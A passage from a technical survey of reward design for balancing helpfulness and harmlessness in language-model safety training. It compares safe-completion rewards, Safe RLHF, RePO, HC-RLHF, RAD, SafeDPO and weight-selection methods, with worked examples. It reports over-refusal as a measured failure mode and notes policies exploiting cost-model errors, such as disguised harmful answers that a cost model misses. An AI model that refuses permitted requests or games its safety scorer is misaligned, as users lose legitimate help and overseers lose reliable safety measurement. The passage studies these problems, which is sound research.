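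Multiplying the two scores would not, by itself, give the policy much incentive to refuse well. A bare refusal is safe but has a helpfulness score near zero, so it gets hardly more reward than a dangerous answer. The helpfulness score therefore also covers indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal. If a fully safe refusal with good alternatives has a helpfulness score of 0.5, its reward is 0.5, so the policy can still get a substantial reward when it should not do what the user asked.

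OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The old rules required the model to refuse requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new rules, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not specific, actionable guidance. If a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should still refuse to give information that would otherwise be allowed.

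To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but different types of safety training. An automated grader then judged four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4.

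Part of that gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2, and useful alternatives 3. The training reward favors much the same behavior. A separate human evaluation is more convincing. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each response.

| Comparison | Share rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
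|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Refusal-trained model | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The helpfulness shares in each pair do not add up to 1 because reviewers could declare a tie. In the controlled pair, the gain in safety is small but statistically significant on the reviewers' full four-point scale, and the gain in helpfulness is large. Safe-completion training also cut the share of responses with the worst safety rating by 33%.

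The comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 isolates the effect of safety training less well. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse and GPT-5 with safe-completions, but the models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Any of these could have helped GPT-5 follow the policy or write better alternatives. They could also explain some of the difference on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, against 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was only about as safe as the refusal-trained one on these prompts, though it was roughly half a point more helpful.

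Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different example responses and was rewarded for indirect help, so a weighted sum with the same examples and scorers might have done as well. The experiment supports safe-completion training as a whole over refusal training, but it does not show that multiplying the scores is better than adding them, or that a product links helpfulness and harmlessness inside the model.

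### What developers disclosed in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training for an openly released model with 501 billion parameters, in which a judge gives each response a pass or a fail. On a harmless request, an answer passes and a refusal fails. On a harmful request, an answer fails, while a refusal or a change of direction passes. Each response gets only one verdict, so no weight is needed to combine scores. The balance depends on the mix of prompts, which had five harmful requests for every harmless one. Safety tasks made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for the model that received this training. Unlike OpenAI's method of multiplying the two scores, this rule gives a refusal with useful alternatives no more credit than one without them.

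During this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Reflection AI then trained the final model to imitate both this safety-trained model and another trained for reasoning and agentic work. This step reversed most of the drop in compliance, raising it by 9.9%, but lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4%. The large share of harmful prompts may explain the initial shift toward refusal, but Reflection AI does not report results for other ratios.

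Increasing model size also reduced over-refusal. In an early test with the same data and recipe, enlarging the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7%, but made the model slightly less harmless, lowering its pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%. Bai and colleagues had found a similar benefit of size in reward models, and this result extends it to policies.

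OpenAI disclosed much less about its newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the rate of safe completions as its main safety measure. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful on legitimate ones. It trained the model to refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so the balance between safety and helpfulness can now vary by user. But the card describes the training only in general terms and gives no reward formula or weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores, or how much of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from changes to the data and other parts of training.

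## How does constrained training set the balance, and what does it guarantee?

In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on harm during training to bring the policy within that limit. With a fixed weighted sum, the developer chooses the weight beforehand, finds out how harmful the policy is only after training it, and has to train again with another weight if the result is unsatisfactory. Dai and colleagues brought constrained training from research on safe reinforcement learning to language models with Safe RLHF.

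### From every response to the average

Ideally, training with Safe RLHF's reward model r and cost model C would

maximize E[r(x,y)] subject to C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can give

An ordinary language model cannot meet this limit exactly, because it gives almost every possible response some probability, however small. Training also sees only a sample of the responses. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced the limit on each response with a limit on the average:

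maximize J_R = E[r(x,y)] subject to J_C = E[C(x,y)] + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin. With d = 0 the average cost must be at most 0, and with d = 3 it must be at most −3. A larger margin should make harmful responses rarer, but it does not directly set how many there are.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a term in the objective, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier λ:

minimize over policies, and maximize over λ ≥ 0, the quantity −J_R + λ·J_C

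If a policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive, and λ·J_C grows without bound as λ increases. If the policy meets the limit, J_C is zero or negative, and the largest possible value of λ·J_C is zero. The minimization therefore rules out every policy that breaks the limit and selects the one with the highest reward among the rest. In practice, the algorithm alternates between small steps that improve the policy at the current λ and small steps that adjust λ to suit the new policy.

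While λ is fixed, the policy maximizes the weighted sum r − λC, so λ is the amount of extra reward needed to offset one extra point of cost. At λ = 2, a response with 3 more points of cost is better only if it has more than 6 extra points of reward.

### One training step

In each step, the policy generates two responses to every prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score them. PPO then updates the policy to increase

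(r − λC) / (1 + λ)

Division by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1+λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1+λ), so the weights always add up to one. Without it, a λ of 9 could make the updates about ten times as large as a λ of 0. The division would also shrink the KL penalty as λ rises, so Dai and colleagues subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. The combined penalty is then (1 + λ)·β/2 times the KL term, and the division leaves a constant coefficient of β/2.

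The algorithm also updates λ. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the average cost, so it uses a moving average over recent batches:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost + d)

where α is the step size. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. The table follows λ through five steps with the settings from the third round of training (d = 3, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1). The average costs are invented.

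| Step | Average cost | Average cost + d | New λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.41 | 41% | 59% |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | 1.19 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | −7 | −4 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |

In the first two steps the policy breaks the limit, so λ rises. At step 3 the average cost is exactly −3 and λ does not change. After that the policy is safer than required and λ falls, so the reward counts for more again.

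How much λ changes at each step depends on its current value. At λ = 1, an average cost 5 points over the limit raises λ by 22%, but at λ = 0.01 the same violation raises it by only 0.2%. If λ becomes very small during a long safe period, it takes many steps to recover.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. Each started from the previous round's policy, which also became the new reference model. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final policy's.

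The final policy also beat Alpaca-7B in direct comparisons, which were converted to Elo scores. The difference between two Elo scores predicts how often one side wins. Based on human judgments, the final policy scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. Based on GPT-4's judgments, it scored 245 and 268 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, gaps of this size mean winning 80% to 89% of comparisons.

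The first round of training noticeably lowered costs, and the second made the remaining harmful responses rarer. The third mainly raised reward, while most responses stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the adjustable multiplier, since the policy was already safe enough that further caution would have brought little benefit.

Factors other than the algorithm also influenced the results. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest policy and added the kinds of prompts that had succeeded to the training set. Some attacks asked the policy to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others exposed partial refusals. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round policy declined to answer but then discussed suitable weapons. Each round also used new comparisons and newly trained reward and cost models. The team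 raised the margin d from 0 to 3 after the first round and also reduced the weight on a separate loss that kept the policy close to Alpaca's example answers.

It is impossible to tell how much of the drop from 53.08% to 2.45% came from the constraint without running another algorithm for three rounds on the same data. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the red-teaming prompts from each phase, so the later policies had trained on attacks similar to some in the test.

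Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF directly with fixed weights by training policies to maximize r − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness too heavily, while weights of 5 and above favored harmlessness too heavily. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those policies still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

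This is good evidence that the adjustable multiplier saves a developer from searching for a weight. It is weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have done as well, since in theory some fixed weight gives the same ideal policy as the constraint, and the team tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Safe RLHF also has its own settings, and the team changed the margin, the starting λ and the step size between rounds.

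### Safe responses can offset harmful ones

Suppose a policy gives ten responses, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9. The average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its responses are harmful. The same can happen when the average is below the limit. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 average −3.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The same flaw can encourage over-refusal, because the objective rewards extra caution on safe answers as much as it rewards removing harm. At λ = 1, replacing a safe, useful answer (cost −2) with a refusal (cost −8) gains 6 points before any loss of reward, the same as replacing a harmful answer (cost 4) with a safe one (cost −2).

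Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). Safe responses then count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. In the first example above, the average becomes 0.9 instead of 0. The average reaches zero only when the policy gives no unsafe responses, so limiting it to zero is equivalent to the original limit on every response.

RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe ones to maximize reward alone, and on the unsafe ones to maximize (r − λC)/(1 + λ). After each batch, it raises λ by an amount proportional to the average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed maximum. Because this average is never negative, λ never falls.

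Peng and colleagues tested the idea on a policy whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost did not make the policy safer, because it already met the limit. RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. In their main experiments, they compared the two methods on two small models.

| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
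|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO did better on every measure. The Llama comparison is cleaner because Peng and colleagues trained both policies themselves, whereas for Alpaca-7B they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. RePO trained against the cost model in the fourth column, so that column favors policies that have learned the model's quirks. GPT-4 ranked the two methods in the same order but rated far fewer responses safe. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set.

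### A guarantee about the average

Even a limit on the average is hard to verify, because training measures the average on a sample of prompts. A policy may meet the limit on those prompts and break it on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with HC-RLHF, a method that bounds the probability of returning a policy that breaks the limit.

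The method first sets some prompts aside. It then trains the policy on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ limit

The factor K allows for sampling error. Training repeatedly checks the policy on the same prompts, so the policy can look safer on them than it really is. Chittepu and colleagues therefore made K larger than a single statistical test would require.

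After training, the policy answers the prompts set aside, and the cost model scores the answers. A t-test gives an upper bound on the true average cost:

upper bound = sample average + t · (sample standard deviation) / √m

where m is the number of answers and t depends on how much risk the developer accepts. If the upper bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

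Suppose the limit is 0, the accepted risk is 10%, and the answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 answers, t is about 1.29 and the upper bound is about 0.15, so the policy fails. With 400 answers, the bound is about −0.18 and it passes. The policy is the same in both cases, but only the larger sample gives enough evidence that it meets the limit.

In 30 trials with a small model and an accepted risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. Every trained policy passed the test, though, so these trials mainly show that the pessimistic training worked and do not show how well the test catches bad policies. In another experiment, with five limits from 0 to −12 and one run of each method per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF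 failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12.

The HC-RLHF policy also did better than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations on 100 prompts. It won 55% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30%, and it won 46% on harmlessness and lost 29%.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. A policy with a cost of −3 on 90% of prompts and 9 on the other 10% has an average cost of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 3.6. With 400 answers, the upper bound on its average cost would be about −1.57, and the policy would pass easily.

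Another problem with the limit is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the classification terms that Safe RLHF uses to set the border between safe and unsafe responses at zero cost. Their method can guarantee that the average cost is probably below zero, but zero may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

### Comparing whole distributions

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method from the same research group, compares the new policy's full distribution of costs with the reference model's. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. When both models' costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the new policy's cost must be no higher than the reference model's at any rank. This condition rules out improving some responses while making the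 worst ones worse.

Dominance is hard to enforce directly, so RAD measures the improvement at each rank, ignores the ranks that got worse, and requires the remaining improvements to average at least κ. An invented example with five responses from each model shows what this relaxation allows.

| Rank | Reference model's cost | Policy's cost | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −2 | −6 | 4 |
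| Second | −1 | −5 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Highest | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The improvements add up to 16, or 3.2 per response. If κ is 3, the policy meets RAD's requirement, although its worst response is more harmful than the reference model's. The average cost fell by only 2.8, from 1 to −1.8, so the policy would fail a requirement that the average fall by 3. With equal weight on every rank, RAD's requirement is looser than a limit on the average, because any policy that lowers the average cost by κ meets it, but so do some policies that lower the average by less. Chittepu and colleagues prove the full guarantee only for the case where no rank gets worse. They report that training usually approaches this case, but the constraint doesn't enforce it.

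RAD is more useful when it gives extra weight to the highest costs. One version uses the weights of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. If only the worst fifth of responses counts, the policy in the table shows no improvement and fails.

To train with this requirement, RAD samples responses from the policy and estimates the policy's cost at many ranks. It then gives a response extra reward for each of these estimates that the response's own cost is below, with the largest bonuses where a reduction would help most. A multiplier like Safe RLHF's sets the weight of these bonuses.

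The experiments fit this analysis. Starting from a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained three policies with each version of RAD and with Safe RLHF. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for the CVaR version. The CVaR policies had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's but lower costs among their worst responses, as the weighting is designed to achieve. They also received lower helpfulness rewards. A milder version, whose weights rise exponentially toward the worst responses, reached 96% without a clear loss of helpfulness.

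Another language model judged which responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, were less harmful. The exponential version of RAD won 28.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 19.9%. The CVaR version won 28.6% and lost 24.9%, a lead smaller than the variation between training runs. With equal weights, RAD lost slightly more often than it won.

### When the multiplier is unstable

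The policy and the multiplier respond to each other with a delay. While the moving average of the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, but the policy needs time to adapt. By the time the average falls below the limit, λ may be so high that the policy becomes overcautious. Then λ falls, and harmful responses can return.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found constrained training highly unstable in *Safe RLHF-V*, their work on models that take images as well as text. They struggled to tell whether a failure came from the preference data, the training settings or the constrained method itself. They used what they call a budget bound to reduce the instability, and report that the final method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

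Pandit and colleagues object that the theory behind the changing multiplier guarantees only that the policies meet the limit on average over training, so the final policy may break it. Averaging the parameters of all the policies from a training run could address this in theory, but they consider it impractical for large models.

They replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximize J_R − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

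Training optimizes the policy for reward alone while the average cost is within the limit, and adds the penalty at its full weight when the average cost exceeds it.

A large enough penalty keeps the violation within any chosen tolerance. Let v be the amount by which the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit. The best policy that stays within the limit incurs no penalty, so the first policy must have an average reward at least λ·v higher to be chosen. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the average rewards can differ by at most R_max, so v is at most R_max/λ. To keep the violation below ε, the developer needs λ ≥ R_max/ε. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues state the same condition for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the difference can then be twice as large, so λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

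The result applies to the ideal policy, which training only approximates. The team uses a moderate λ without calculating R_max, so the bound does not directly cover its trained policies. A fixed penalty may not end the oscillation either, because the weight on cost jumps between zero and λ whenever the average crosses the limit.

The penalty still acts on the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. This is less of a problem with their cost model because it outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 1, the average is 0.1, and the safe responses cannot bring it down to zero. Limiting the average cost therefore roughly limits the share of harmful responses.

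People preferred the policy trained with both the fixed penalty and the new cost model over those trained with other methods about 60% of the time, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This result does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the cost model.

Calculating λ once and keeping it fixed also avoids the feedback loop. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model with frozen parameters. For a fixed λ, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp((r − λC)/β). The derivative of its average cost with respect to λ is −Var(C)/β, averaged over prompts. Variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the average cost.

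This makes the right λ easy to find. The method, called LARA, samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and uses them to estimate the average cost at any λ. It then finds λ by binary search. For example, if the average cost is above the limit at λ = 1 and below it at λ = 3, LARA tries 2 next. When a user sends a prompt, the frozen model writes several responses and LARA returns the one with the highest r − λC. LARA worked better than the other ways of steering a frozen model that Chittepu and colleagues tried, and came close to methods that retrain the model. The limit still applies only to the average cost, so individual responses can exceed it.

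### Returning to a limit on every response

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go back to the goal that Safe RLHF had set aside, a limit on the cost of every response. They show that the ideal policy under this limit has a simple form. If every unsafe response receives a reward of minus infinity, the usual formula gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) for safe responses, and π*(y|x) = 0 for unsafe ones

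If the reference model gives a dangerous answer 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, the ideal policy refuses every time, however high the reward for the dangerous answer. This result requires the reference model to have at least some minimum probability of responding safely to each prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a refusal is always a possible safe response.

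The same reasoning leads to a simple training method. With a reward of minus infinity for unsafe responses, a safe response must beat an unsafe one in every comparison. SafeDPO therefore edits the helpfulness comparisons before training:

- If the preferred response is safe, the comparison stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the method drops the comparison.

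In the serial killer example, SafeDPO swaps the full answer and the refusal, so the policy learns to prefer the refusal. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss on the edited data, with no reward model, cost model or multiplier. An optional margin requires a larger gap between safe and unsafe responses. In theory, the margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged. In the experiments, safety was high at every margin from 0 to 20, and a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

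Only the ideal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability. A real network trains on a limited number of comparisons, about 27,000 here, and can only make unsafe responses less likely. The network learns nothing from prompts with two unsafe responses, because the method drops those comparisons.

In a human evaluation on 100 questions, SafeDPO was about as safe and helpful as Safe RLHF, with a much simpler procedure. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, while Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. The model from which both had started scored only 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness, so by this measure both methods lost much of its helpfulness. Dai and colleagues' judges had instead found large gains in helpfulness over Alpaca-7B. Kim and colleagues link similar discrepancies in their own results to different criteria for helpfulness, and their starting model also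 differed from Dai and colleagues'.

A stricter limit can also increase over-refusal. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. On the unsafe prompts, SafeDPO gave no harmful responses, while 15.5% of Safe RLHF's responses were harmful. On the safe prompts, SafeDPO wholly or partly refused 12.4%, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO therefore gave 31 fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF but wholly or partly refused 23 more safe prompts.

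Removing the comparisons in which the preferred response was unsafe worked much less well. A policy trained this way refused almost none of the safe prompts but gave harmless responses to only 26.5% of the unsafe ones. The swapped comparisons evidently matter, because they teach the policy which responses to avoid.

### Errors in the cost model and changes in the prompts

A limit on cost prevents only the unsafe responses that the cost model rates as unsafe. Suppose the reference model gives an openly dangerous answer to a certain request 90% of the time, a disguised dangerous answer 5% of the time, and a refusal 5% of the time. The cost model correctly rates the open answer as unsafe but wrongly rates the disguised one as safe. Under a limit on every response, the ideal policy drops the open answer and chooses between the other two. If the disguised answer earns 2 more points of reward than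 the refusal and β is 1, the policy gives the disguised answer 88% of the time, even though the cost model rates all of its responses as safe.

False alarms cause the opposite problem, and they matter more under a stricter limit. A limit on the average cost still allows a policy to give a useful answer that the cost model wrongly flags, as long as other responses have low costs, but a limit on every response rules that answer out. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model heavily penalized some harmless responses because they contained alarming words. SafeDPO has no cost model, but it depends in the same way on the safety labels, which annotators often disagree about.

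The guarantees also depend on which prompts the developer samples. Suppose a policy has an average cost of −4 on ordinary prompts and 6 on attacks. If a tenth of the training prompts are attacks, the overall average is −3, which meets a limit of −3. If half of the prompts after release are attacks, the same policy's average rises to 1. HC-RLHF's final test would not detect this, because the prompts it sets aside have the same mix as the training prompts. Chittepu and colleagues state that they assume the mix stays the same after release, and note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. LARA has the same problem if its small set of prompts differs from what users later send.

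Limits on every response are no safer in this respect, because training applies them only to responses to the sampled prompts. Dai and colleagues added successful attacks to the training prompts between rounds. This brings the prompts closer to what a determined user might try, but covers only the kinds of attack that the red team has found.

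## Does a constraint reach anything a weighted sum cannot?

If training could find the best of all possible policies, a weighted sum could reach every policy that a constraint can. Every achievable limit on average harm would lead to the same policy as some fixed weight on harm, and vice versa. The two approaches still give different results in experiments, and these differences must come from what a network can represent or how well training finds the optimum.

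### One policy, two descriptions

Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty, with an average cost of at most L. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − λ*·C(x,y))/β)

for a particular number λ*. This is also the ideal policy for the weighted sum r − λ*C. A developer who knew λ* could therefore forget about the limit and train with a fixed weight.

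The way to find λ* is through the dual function. For each λ of zero or more, D(λ) is the highest value that any policy can reach on

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·(E[C] − L)

With a fixed reward, the best achievable value of the penalized objective is β times the logarithm of the normalizing sum Z(x), averaged over prompts. This gives D a closed form:

D(λ) = β · E_x[log Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − λC(x,y))/β)] + λL

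The λ term never lowers the score of a policy that meets the limit L, so D(λ) is at least the best value achievable within the limit. Strong duality means that the minimum of D equals that value, and it holds here if some policy keeps its average cost strictly below L. The slope of D at λ is L minus the average cost of the optimal policy for that λ, so if D reaches its minimum at some λ* above zero, the average cost there equals L. If maximizing reward alone meets the limit, λ* is zero.

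An example with three possible responses to one request makes this concrete. Let β be 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful full answer | 0.5 | 2 | +1 |

With reward alone, the three responses have weights of 0.2, 0.3·e and 0.5·e², or 0.20, 0.82 and 3.69. Dividing by their sum gives the harmful response a probability of 0.78. A multiplier of λ scales the weights of both safe responses by e^λ and the weight of the harmful one by e^(−λ).

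| Limit on average cost | λ* | Refusal | Partial answer | Harmful answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.74 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| −0.8 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

For a limit of 0, D is 1.55 at λ = 0, falls to its lowest point of 1.35 at λ = 0.65, and is 1.42 at λ = 1. The policy in the second row has an average reward of 1.40 and a KL penalty of 0.05, and the difference is also 1.35.

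The partial answer stays about four times as likely as the refusal in every row because the two have the same cost. Here the limit removes harm without favoring refusals among the safe responses, but it would favor them if the cost model assigned them a lower cost.

The equivalence also works in reverse. A developer who fixes the weight at 1 gets a policy with an average cost of −0.34. No other policy with an average cost at or below −0.34 can have a higher penalized reward, because it would then also have a higher weighted sum, which the first policy already maximizes. A limit of −0.34 therefore gives the same policy as a weight of 1. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ, which changes the weights relative to the KL penalty, but a fixed sum with those weights still has the same ideal policy.

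### Computing the weight before training

Huang and colleagues turned this into a training method. It samples responses from the reference model, scores them for reward and safety, and finds the λ that minimizes D. These steps don't require training the policy, and the same scores can be reused for many limits. LARA later used a similar calculation to steer a model without changing its parameters.

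The method then trains the policy once, with λ fixed. It draws a winner for each pair of responses from a Bradley-Terry model with the combined score r − λC. It trains on these artificial comparisons with the DPO loss, so it needs no reinforcement learning.

Huang and colleagues require the policy to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin, rather than to meet an absolute limit. The method can therefore use a scorer trained only on comparisons, because the scorer's arbitrary zero point cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. But a policy that meets the margin isn't necessarily safe, since it could be much safer than a very harmful reference model and still be harmful.

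The experiments used Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The calculation used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and margins from −1.4 to 5.4 gave multipliers from 0.1 to 2.0. It also predicted how much safer each trained policy would be, and the measured improvements were close to the predictions.

About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate of λ. The number of responses per prompt mattered more. With fewer than about 100, the estimate was too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because a strict limit requires the policy to favor responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the sample contains few of them, it takes a larger λ to reach the same average safety.

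### Why did fixed weights lose one comparison and win another?

Dai and colleagues found that policies trained with fixed weights improved less than the one trained with an adjustable multiplier. But Huang and colleagues trained with fixed weights and reported a better trade-off than Safe RLHF. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their policies were the safest of those they compared at any given level of helpfulness.

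The results are consistent with the theory and with each other, because neither experiment compared ideal policies. Dai and colleagues had to guess the weights, and in the three-response example their seven guesses would give the following policies.

| Weight on cost | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful answer | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.06 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

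Three of the seven runs would produce almost the same policy, and none would come close to a target of 0.10, which needs a weight of 1.74. An adjustable multiplier would reach that weight without a search. Minimizing the dual function would too, which is why Huang and colleagues could fix the weight without guessing.

Their comparison also changed the training algorithm, from PPO to a DPO-style loss, and compared a series of policies with a single released model from Safe RLHF's first round. That model seems to have been far more cautious than the cost limit required. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports that its average cost on 2,000 test prompts was −11.64, although the limit was 0. At the ideal optimum, the average cost would equal the limit unless maximizing reward alone already met the limit. So training probably stopped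 while λ was still too high, or the test prompts were easier than the training prompts. Either way, the model earned less reward than it could have within the limit.

Training can also fall short of the optimum when the methods being compared use the same weighted sum. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model that takes the weights as an input, so a user can choose any weights without retraining. Each training step draws random weights for helpfulness and harmlessness and inserts them into small matrices added to every layer of the network. The researchers compared this model with 11 models trained separately, each for one fixed pair of weights. The shared model had the better front, even though each separate model had to learn only one balance, so the separate models cannot all have reached the optimum for their weights. The researchers suggest that learning about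 one balance helped the shared model with the others.

### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced models

Developers who want to offer several balances between helpfulness and harmlessness often train with evenly spaced weights, which can be wasteful. In the example, raising the weight from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the harmful answer from 0.33 to 0.06, but raising it from 5 to 6 barely changes it.

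This pattern arises because the average cost falls at a rate of Var(C)/β as λ rises. With costs of +1 and −1, the variance is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. It is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.36 when p is 0.1, and close to zero when the policy almost never gives the harmful answer. Changing the weight therefore has the most effect when the policy gives harmful and harmless answers at similar rates.

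Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive a similar rule for weighted sums of two rewards, R₁ and R₂, with weights w and 1 − w. For a single prompt, the pair of scores moves along the front at a speed of

√(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(R₁ − R₂)/β

where the variance is over responses from the ideal policy at that weight. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled along the front, and a developer can choose weights that divide this distance equally.

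The speed is unknown for a language model, so SURF estimates it. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy for each, and measures the gaps between the policies' scores. It then moves the weights closer together where the gaps were large and further apart where they were small, and continues training from the existing policies.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighboring policies was 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced the ratio to 2.9 with the same training budget per policy, though the ratio varied a lot between batches of test prompts. The test did not involve harmlessness, but the formula applies to any two rewards. The formula assumes that a weighted sum can reach the whole front, so better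 spacing cannot recover a balance that no weight produces.

### Models that no weight selects

A weighted sum can miss part of a front that is not convex. Suppose that only three models are achievable.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 65 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 90 |

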